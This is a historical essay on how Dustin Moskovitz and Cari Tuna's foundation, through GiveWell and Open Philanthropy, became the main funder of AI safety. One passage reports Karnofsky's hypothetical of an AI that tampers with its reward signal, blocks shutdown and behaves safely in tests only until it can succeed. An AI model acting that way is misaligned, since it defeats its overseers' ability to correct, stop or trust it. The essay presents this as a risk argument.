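# Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's 2010 Giving Pledge, Good Ventures and the funding of AI safety

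## The pledge and the new foundation, 2010 to 2014

Dustin Moskovitz is a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Cari Tuna, whom he later married, was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. In December 2010 Moskovitz, joined by Tuna, promised most of his wealth to charity, and in 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give it away. *A Letter From Our Founders* puts their giving so far at more than $5 billion, for work on problems ranging from malaria and lead poisoning to pandemics and AI. Good Ventures has become the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which here means research, policy work and training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Most of its grants are chosen by Coefficient Giving, which grew out of a small charity evaluator called GiveWell and was known as Open Philanthropy for years, until November 2025.

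### The fortune and the promise

Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, which he left in late 2008 to start Asana while keeping his shares. In *Charity on a grand scale*, a June 2011 Fortune article, Loomis (2011) estimated his stake at 6% of a company that investors had just valued at $50 billion, which made him worth about $3 billion on paper. Cha (2014) reported in the Washington Post article *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* that the Forbes estimate had reached $8.1 billion by December 2014.

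Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates had launched the Giving Pledge in June 2010. It asks very rich people to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or by will. When Giving Pledge (2010) announced 17 more families on 8 December, Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg among them, it called the promise "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract". The signers pool no money and agree on no causes. One who never gave a cent would break his word and no law. (The December announcement has Moskovitz's name alone; the couple's page on the pledge's website has both, and Cha calls them the youngest couple ever to sign.)

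Moskovitz and Tuna's pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), is three short paragraphs long and begins in Moskovitz's voice. He says he was lucky to help create Facebook and earned more than he ever expected. He regards the money as a tool for bringing more benefit to the world, not as personal wealth. He then introduces Tuna as the partner who shares his priorities, and switches from "I" to "we". Over the next few years, they would begin to identify the causes where their contributions had the most leverage, and would give and invest "with both urgency and mindfulness". Their goal was a safer, healthier and more economically empowered global community. The letter doesn't specify a percentage or a cause, and it doesn't mention AI.

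The couple soon planned to give away more than the half of their fortune that the pledge required. Moskovitz told Loomis in 2011 that he would eventually give almost all of his money to philanthropy, leaving perhaps $10 million at most to each child he might have. In 2013 he wrote on Quora, in a passage that Cha quotes, that the two intended "not to have much left when we die". On the 2014 estimate, the pledge required them to give a little over $4 billion, either during their lives or by will, while their own goal meant giving nearly $8 billion within their lifetimes.

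The deadline probably matters more than the doubling. Spending $8 billion over fifty years means finding good uses for about $160 million a year, even if the fortune never grows, and this one was growing fast. In 2010 the couple were in their mid-twenties, had little experience of philanthropy and had not chosen a field.

### Good Ventures and the search for causes

The couple created Good Ventures in May 2011, according to *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school teaching case (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015). Good Ventures is a private foundation, a charity funded by its founders rather than the public. InfluenceWatch, a partisan website about donors and advocacy groups, lists Tuna as its president and Moskovitz as its treasurer. The site also distinguishes the nonprofit from another entity of the same name, presumably an investment company. That would fit the couple's promise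 in their letter to invest as well as donate, but the early grants went through the foundation.

Accounts differ on when Tuna left journalism. Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray say she quit the Journal in 2010 to work full time on the couple's giving, which looks slightly early. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, Tuna wrote in December 2011 that about a year earlier she had still been "preparing to transition" out of reporting. Loomis reported in June 2011 that she had quit and begun the new work. Cha also gives 2011, as does *Cari Tuna*, a biographical entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement. So she most likely decided to leave in 2010 and left in the first half of 2011.

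Moskovitz was busy with Asana, so the job of working out what to fund fell to Tuna. She treated it as a reporting assignment, reading up on the history of philanthropy and interviewing several hundred people over about three years. She visited Washington think tanks, health clinics in Burma and villages in Kenya. Most people she asked told her to start from something she cared about. They pointed to the $100 million that Zuckerberg and his wife had given to Newark's schools, and to Google's Sergey Brin, who carries a gene that raises his risk of Parkinson's disease and had given $150 million to research on it. Tuna told Cha that this approach can work well, but that a donor guided only by passion misses a lot of possible impact.

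She began giving money away before the interviews ended. In December 2011 Good Ventures gave GiveWell $50,000 to spend as it liked, and called this a "learning grant", meant to teach the foundation about an organisation or cause that it found promising. GiveWell's *Near-term grantmaking*, a blog post from June 2013, gives the fullest account of the idea. A charity will tell a supporter things that it will not tell an outside evaluator, so a grant can give the donor access to information. A grant can also pay directly for useful research, or serve as an experiment, where the donor funds a project based on a belief and watches what happens. GiveWell was wary of the experiments because finding out what a project achieved takes a lot of work, and a donor who skips that work can easily learn nothing.

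By Cha's count, the couple had made 61 grants worth nearly $45 million by the end of 2014. That was a large sum for a learning exercise, but about half of one per cent of Forbes's estimate of their wealth.

### The partnership with GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst, and his colleague Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Karnofsky had tried to give away $5,000 of his own and found he could not compare what different charities achieved. Tuna learned of GiveWell in late 2010 from *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that many people in rich countries can give with little sacrifice. Around the same time, a mutual friend introduced her to Karnofsky.

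In an early conversation he described iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability worldwide. Adding iodine to salt prevents it very cheaply. Moskovitz and Tuna call this conversation a turning point. As Americans they had always taken iodised salt for granted, and they began to wonder how many other problems were like it.

Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That September, Karnofsky's *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) introduced a new branch of GiveWell's research. Until then GiveWell had considered only charities in fields it had chosen in advance. It had also needed charities that could absorb almost any sum, because it didn't know how much money its recommendations would bring them. GiveWell Labs would take about a quarter of the research time and consider any opportunity in any sector, with at least $1 million that donors had committed beforehand. In December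 Tuna announced Good Ventures' first large grants on GiveWell's advice: $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets, and $250,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell ranked them first and second that year. Good Ventures' *Against Malaria Foundation* lists learning how to scale up a proven programme and coordinate with governments among the expected benefits.

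*GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012) announced the partnership in June 2012. The two organizations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, keeping one list of priorities and splitting the work. If someone brought Tuna a proposal in an area that GiveWell was handling, she would pass it on rather than evaluate it herself. The two would also try to share confidential material and coordinate hiring, and GiveWell planned to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. They later shared an office there. GiveWell noted that Good Ventures held the lease and donated GiveWell's part of the cost.

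Over the next two years Labs came to resemble a foundation's research department. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) described Good Ventures as the first intended user of Labs' recommendations. He treated "the cause", rather than the charity or project, as the thing to study. Seven causes, none of them AI, seemed ready for deeper work: labour mobility, geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control and the history of philanthropy. Two months later Good Ventures gave GiveWell $675,000 for research expenses, mainly to hire consultants.

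In August 2014 GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the work had become very different from GiveWell's search for proven charities serving the global poor. "Open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the reasoning. At first the project had only a brand and a website, and everyone working on it was formally attached to GiveWell or Good Ventures.

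### Who decided what

Good Ventures had a great deal of money but almost no staff. In a paper for its board in July 2012, GiveWell assumed "possibly only one staffer" at the foundation. Later the foundation had none and worked from recommendations. So it matters how much the donors decided what to fund and how much the researchers did.

Formally, GiveWell and Good Ventures each kept full authority over its own funds and none over the other's. When they could not agree, they acted separately. By 2013, the two assessed possible grants together by default, and Good Ventures made the final decision. If GiveWell strongly supported a grant that Good Ventures declined, it could look for another donor.

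A veto gives donors only limited control, because they can approve or refuse only what reaches them, and whoever decides how much study each cause gets has already settled much of the outcome. Karnofsky reported in 2012 that the researchers and donors had not yet had a disagreement they could not resolve. That could mean that the researchers were leading, that the donors were, or that the two sides thought alike. The last explanation seems the best one for these years, because Tuna sat on GiveWell's board and in 2014 was one of four people researching causes full time, so she was approving work she had helped to do. The arrangement would mean something different once the research staff grew and she stepped back from it.

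GiveWell, by contrast, worried that the donor would have too much influence. Good Ventures had covered about 10% of GiveWell's operating budget in 2011. The board paper warned that closer ties would make it harder for GiveWell to keep control of its research agenda, or to be seen to keep it. It also noted that many small donors provide a more stable base than a few large ones, since losing one large donor could greatly reduce the money GiveWell directed. The options ranged from a full merger to a cap on how much support either side could give the other. The board chose close cooperation, without a merger and without GiveWell becoming Good Ventures' consultant. The paper also insisted that the new donor had not prompted the turn towards foundation-style work. The dates at least partly support this, since GiveWell was considering funding specific projects in February 2011, two months before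 Tuna joined the board.

### Three tests for a cause

The partners were open to any cause, so to make a short list they needed a way to compare causes as different as asteroids and prisons. Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* set out three criteria in May 2014. Importance is how much good a small, medium or large victory would do. Tractability is how likely such a victory is, in the short or long run. Crowdedness is how much others are already doing towards the same goal, and whether they leave gaps. People now usually refer to crowdedness by its opposite, neglectedness.

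A month later Alexander Berger, also of GiveWell, applied the tests to global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could change humanity's long-term course for the worse. Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* cited an estimate of 1 in 700,000 for the yearly chance that an asteroid big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe hits the Earth, or about 1 in 7,000 over a century. But NASA had already tracked 93% of asteroids that size, and none was on course to hit, so only 7% of the risk remained, or roughly 1 in 100,000 for the century.

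Biosecurity covers pandemics, bioterrorism and the misuse of biotechnology. For his leading candidates, including biosecurity, Berger guessed that the chance of extreme harm over the next 50 to 100 years was perhaps 1% or more. Taken at face value, that is about a thousand times the asteroid figure. Asteroids were more tractable, since the tracking plainly worked, but NASA and a private foundation were already working on them. Berger knew of one American foundation working on biosecurity, at a low level. He put biosecurity at the top of his list and dropped asteroids from it.

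The ranking is less solid than the numbers suggest. The asteroid figure comes from counting asteroids, but the 1% is a judgement, which Berger himself called very difficult to quantify. The US government was also spending about $5 billion a year on biosecurity, so the field counts as neglected only if one looks at philanthropy alone. Berger argued that private money faces different constraints and might influence how the government spends its much larger sums. That is plausible, but it is not part of the three tests. Karnofsky thought the team could do little more than tell an enormously important policy area from a middling or minor one, so he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one test and did reasonably well on the others. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* now puts significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which is hard to predict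 over several years, a change that favours large and uncertain problems.

In June 2014 AI stood third on Berger's list, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. The investigation was unfinished and his colleagues were divided, and the first grants came later. The subject came in through a list of causes that Tuna started in a Google document in 2011, which grew to hundreds of entries, from malaria to marijuana policy. A strange idea was easy to add, and it then got a few calls to experts and some reading before anyone had to take a view on it. The wording of the Giving Pledge played no part. A signer can satisfy it with university buildings or an art museum, and if Tuna had taken the advice to follow her passions, the couple could have kept their promise without making any grants on AI.

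Even a search open to any cause is shaped by the people who suggest causes and answer questions about them. Berger acknowledged that most of the people he could find who compared catastrophic risks with one another were connected to effective altruism, a community that took a strong interest in such risks and already had strong ties to GiveWell.

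## How AI safety became one of the causes, 2012 to 2020

Karnofsky first heard the argument for AI safety in 2007, the year he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, and long before AI reached GiveWell's list of catastrophic risks in 2014. He heard it from people who would later belong to effective altruism. They told him about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit founded in 2000 that wanted to prepare humanity for machines more intelligent than people, and about its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a piece for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

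### The case against the Singularity Institute

Once GiveWell Labs was open to every kind of cause, Karnofsky felt he owed the Singularity Institute's supporters an explanation. He gave a long one in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood the institute's view, someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It would pursue some goal, nobody would be able to stop it, and unless that goal closely fitted human values, it would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI before anyone built AGI.

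Karnofsky did not think anyone could rely on such a theory. Even if the institute produced an argument that its design was safe, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked it, he thought the chance of catastrophe from switching the machine on would still be above 90%. In his experience "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and this plan allowed no trial run.

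Karnofsky also thought the institute had the wrong kind of machine in mind. He called software like Google Maps a tool, because it displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide what to do about it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result itself. Practically all software worked as a tool, and he saw no reason why AGI could not. He thought a tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people design a safe agent later. Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it ignored how ordinary software works.

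The forecast itself seemed too specific to him. Computers were already beating people at one task after another, so less capable programs might change the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived, which would make a theory from 2012 useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter. He therefore thought the institute's work would most probably have no effect. If it had any effect, he expected it to be harmful, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents.

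Some of his complaints were about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, it avoided tests of its own ability, and its staff seemed to believe without much evidence that they were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, in a year when its whole budget was $541,080. Karnofsky also rejected a common plea from its supporters, that with stakes so high even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. (He noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.)

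Yet he called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside until a better option appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either right or ones the institute had never clearly answered. By 2015 Muehlhauser was working for GiveWell.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

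Karnofsky (2016) announced his reversal that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and described it at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His change of mind mattered more than one person's usually would because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people, including him, major weight in choosing its causes and grants.

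In 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that since they had not endorsed the institute, they probably had a strong rebuttal they weren't bothering to publish. He guessed that the rebuttal had to do with tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco, began meeting people who worked on AI, and learned that most of their colleagues had no rebuttal. They weren't interested, or they were afraid of looking unserious.

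In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a highly intelligent machine with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning the difficulty of giving machines goals that match what people want. Karnofsky read the critics and found them unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Open Philanthropy attended, persuaded him that the hidden rebuttal did not exist.

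Karnofsky had taken the experts' silence for disagreement, but he now thought they hadn't paid attention to the question. That seems right, but it only removes a reason to dismiss the danger and doesn't show that the danger is real. His technical views, which bear more directly on the 2012 critique, had also changed. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. He had pictured a tool that laid out its reasoning for the user, but deep learning, which trains large networks on data, tended to produce systems whose workings nobody could easily inspect. He still saw some hope for tools, but less than before.

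Karnofsky also became less doubtful about theory without feedback. He had thought that good work almost always needs quick, measurable results to guide it. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he found many foundations and thinkers that had done good work without such results. Jeremy Bentham, for example, used fairly simple logic to argue for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women when many people found those conclusions repugnant. Such examples are weak evidence, since the thinkers people remember are the ones who were right. Karnofsky knew about this problem but thought it did not explain everything he had found.

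### AI under the three tests

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in March 2015. In 2016 it devoted more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause.

The argument that AI safety was important rested on the prospect of transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. He was only fairly confident of that figure, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. In a survey of leading AI researchers, half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024. Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he thought people had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three researchers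 he described as close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the dangers in 2016. Someone might misuse a transformative system, for instance to run a dictatorship, or a system might cause an accident by pursuing the goal its programmers had specified instead of the one they meant. His example was a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable successor, able to act in the world, could get a perfect score by tampering with the signal that reports it, and then stop anyone from switching it off. It might look safe in every test, because it would try this only once it understood enough to succeed. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely overall. But he considered the stakes so much higher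 than those of the American policy causes he had studied that a 10% chance that the risks would matter within 20 years was enough to justify working on them.

Very few people were funding this work. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* names one large donor, Elon Musk, who had given $10 million. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had about $1 million a year. By comparison, Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind. For a while Karnofsky worried that Bostrom's book and Musk's gift had already drawn in enough money. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, a new nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

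Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding AI safety. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky replied that he could find no systematic argument for such long timescales, and developments in the ten years since have fit his view better than Ng's. Open Philanthropy took another objection more seriously. If the danger was decades off, other people would do the important work once they could see it coming, with methods not yet invented, making anything done in 2016 redundant. Karnofsky himself had long found this objection persuasive.

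His answer was that early work mattered most if transformative AI came soon, and in that case the methods of 2016 would probably still be relevant. A research field also takes years to grow, and even if the first papers proved useless, the people who wrote them would still be around later, with experience. I find this a good argument for training researchers but a weaker one for any particular line of research. Open Philanthropy seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it planned to fund academic centres, fellowships and policy analysts as well as technical projects. Its main aim was to increase the number of able people thinking about the problem.

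Karnofsky acknowledged that alarmist publicity could lead governments to regulate AI too early, which he thought would do harm. He also feared that he was in an echo chamber of advisers and effective altruists who shared his views. To check, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but this is less reassuring because a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptics declined to talk.

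### The first grants

The first large AI grant added to a programme that Musk had funded. He had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the volunteer-run group behind the Puerto Rico conference, and the institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it. Nearly 300 applied, asking for around $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy reviewed the proposals with Amodei's help and decided that good ones would go unfunded. It added $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, and the programme was able to support 37 projects. Open Philanthropy wanted to support the research and also to avoid discouraging the first academics who applied for AI safety money. The institute was helping to judge the proposals while also raising funds, which gave it a reason to praise them, and Open Philanthropy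 found fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the grant was meant to win AI safety a recognised place in academic computer science and to give curious researchers somewhere to study the subject and perhaps build a career in it. Russell would not have announced a centre without substantial new money. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It renewed its support in January 2021 with nearly $12 million (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*).

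The decision on MIRI was harder. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records a grant of $500,000 in August 2016, the same month as the Berkeley grant. Open Philanthropy had first reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers read the papers, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. They judged the work as a whole to be about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time to discuss the work properly. If that is true, Open Philanthropy could not have learned much from the review.

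Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and turned down the larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had described the value alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else was thinking about it, and the advisers agreed that this deserved some support. They were also unsure of their verdict. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a further grant of $3.75 million over three years, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another of about $2.65 million over two. Within seven years of Karnofsky's critique, Open Philanthropy had promised almost $7 million of Moskovitz and Tuna's money to MIRI, which he had advised donors not to support.

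### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a far larger grant, this one to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this arrangement in response.

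Open Philanthropy (2017) said that it was funding OpenAI mainly to form a partnership with it. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a few leading laboratories would have much more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. The partnership would let it encourage research on alignment, learn where the field was going and get to know the best researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. When OpenAI started, it wanted to distribute AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement about strategy.

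It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely on the word of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and in 2021 she, her brother and Olah were among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, where Karnofsky later took a job.

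Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money meant little to OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion, but that Open Philanthropy's public approval made OpenAI look like a safety project. Some critics now think that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous and that Open Philanthropy shares the blame.

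Karnofsky, who held the seat until 2021, has since defended it as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early stage. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter argues that young organisations routinely give seats to their large early backers. On this account, OpenAI's Sam Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would have been content with a refusal. That weakens the charge that the $30 million sped OpenAI up, because a company that could do without the money would presumably have grown anyway. It doesn't answer Hoffman's complaint, which also assumes that OpenAI could do without the money.

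In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The commenter concedes that a single director's influence is very hard to establish, and is unsure what anyone can legally reveal. Outsiders therefore have to judge the grant mostly without seeing the benefit meant to justify it.

### Independence and a larger bet

In June 2017 Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell. Karnofsky went with it, while Hassenfeld stayed to run GiveWell. GiveWell kept to proven charities, while Open Philanthropy, funded chiefly by Moskovitz and Tuna, practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail in the hope that a few would succeed enormously. The split made it easier for GiveWell's donors to see what they were supporting. It also left the AI work in an organisation that had few donors to answer to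 besides the couple.

The largest grant for AI in these years funded advice to government. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* announced $55 million over five years for a new think tank in Washington, known as CSET. Its head, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky's critique in 2012, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy expected that officials would eventually have to make decisions about AI, perhaps in a hurry, and would need good advice. It worried that they cared too much about staying ahead of other countries, because a lead in technology does not prevent accidents and can set off an arms race.

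Open Philanthropy saw a risk that CSET would draw attention to AI and bring on the early regulation Karnofsky had feared, but it trusted Matheny to be careful. The grant also extended a small network. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had been a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left the board.

By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million for work on AI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. About three quarters of that went to CSET and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was still giving less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

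Much smaller grants later went to training new researchers. MATS, which started in late 2021, pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy recommended $709,567 to AI Safety Support to extend the programme so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue. Karnofsky had wanted programmes like this in 2016, when he argued that the people would outlast the first research projects.

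## How the field came to depend on one couple's money, 2021 to 2025

Many of the groups that took up AI safety in the early 2020s were small nonprofits with nothing to sell, so they depended on grants. Only a handful of funders made such grants, and the largest was Open Philanthropy, which spent Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

### How large the share was

The usual estimates of AI safety funding go back to a single spreadsheet by Stephen McAleese, who posted *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* on the forum LessWrong in July 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He used the funders' public grant databases and found that Open Philanthropy had given away about $2.8 billion since 2017, the year it became independent, including about $336 million (12%) for AI safety. He gives no end date for the count, which probably runs to 2023 or 2024. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000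 and the average $1.67 million, so a few very large grants made up much of the total.

The 12% measures how much of Open Philanthropy's giving went to AI, not how much the field relied on it. People often say that the couple supplied about 60% of the AI safety money from outside the AI companies. That figure does not appear in McAleese's text, but his numbers for 2023 come close to it. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, spent about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the roughly $80 million total was 57%, or 60% counting the half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that it supplied.

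This leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, whose cost McAleese estimated separately. He guessed how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, then roughly doubled their salaries to cover computing, offices and other expenses. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Including it lowers Open Philanthropy's share to a little over 40%. But nonprofits couldn't apply for the money companies spent on their own safety teams, so the higher figure is a better guide to the funding a small research group could seek.

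McAleese counted only work on the risks of advanced AI, not research on bias, privacy or jobs. He left most small donors out of his chart, along with a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in all the years he counted. The institute was slow to spend it, and one reader guessed that it would spend far less than $30 million in 2024. The field therefore had other money, but it lacked a second donor with the staff and the will to pay it out.

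### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have found another major funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, and in February his foundation opened the Future Fund. By August, on McAleese's estimate, the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to a research group called Ought. Tallinn's fund, by comparison, has given about $53 million since 2019.

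FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. A court can take back payments that a failing company made shortly before it collapsed, and many recipients had to return grants dating from after 11 August. McAleese therefore stopped his count at the start of August. He warns that even the $32 million may be too high, because the fund may not have paid every grant it announced.

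Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it could expect many of the Future Fund's grantees to turn to it for funding. Its own capital had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, but honoured existing ones. It hoped to settle its plans in about a month.

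The pause ended around the turn of the year, after Open Philanthropy hurriedly worked out what it could still afford. Staff ranked nearly every grant it had made in these fields over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers by how much good each dollar seemed to do. They then calculated how much they could spend each year before the money ran out. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. These rates are close enough that Open Philanthropy could set a budget without deciding how long the money should last.

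About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had recently granted would have qualified outright under the new bar. Another 30% would have qualified only under some conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Its best single guess was that 55% would have qualified, so by that estimate it would have turned down nearly half of its own recent giving. It still expected total spending in these fields to hold steady or rise, because there were now many more good applicants. But a group could lose its funding without doing any worse work, just because the bar had risen, and after November 2022 it had few other funders to turn to.

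### The withdrawals of 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and enter no new ones for the time being. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one field. The foundation had expanded very quickly, and its leaders no longer had the time and energy that each new area took. They wanted to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies they felt "more bought in" to. They apologised to the grantees, acknowledged that they were probably passing up good opportunities, and stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

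Good Ventures published no list of the areas it was leaving, so grantees and other donors pieced one together. The areas included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed shrimp and insects, as well as research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Good Ventures also stopped funding a number of Republican-leaning think tanks and much of the rationality community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism. The rationality groups that lost funding included MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had begun funding in 2016, and LessWrong.

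A funder can provide most of the money in a very small field with less than 5% of a very large budget. In the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor says Good Ventures' money had supported much of the recent work on invertebrates and wild animals at the research group Rethink Priorities. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to keep the insect research going through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor suspected that the group had also lost significant money for research on digital minds, but called this speculative.

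Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news in a forum post, also called *An update from Good Ventures*. He called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. He also said his staff would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. This probably affected more people than the list of abandoned areas did, because applicants may not write proposals they expect to be refused, and programme officers may not send such proposals up for approval.

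### What Moskovitz said, and what Habryka said

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics under Berger's post. Most of them thought he was protecting his reputation, an explanation he said was too narrow. He wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and more when he lacked conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced that insects deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he would rather someone who felt strongly about the cause took over.

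Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did. He wrote that he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He thought the rationalists' habit of judging ideas apart from the people who hold them made room for fringe opinions. He could not set the community's norms, he wrote, but "I can control whether I fuel it." When someone suggested that he endow an independent organisation and let it choose the grants, he replied that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the distinction between him and the organisation. In 2019 the couple had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. People in the city still blamed Moskovitz, although he had not voted for Boudin.

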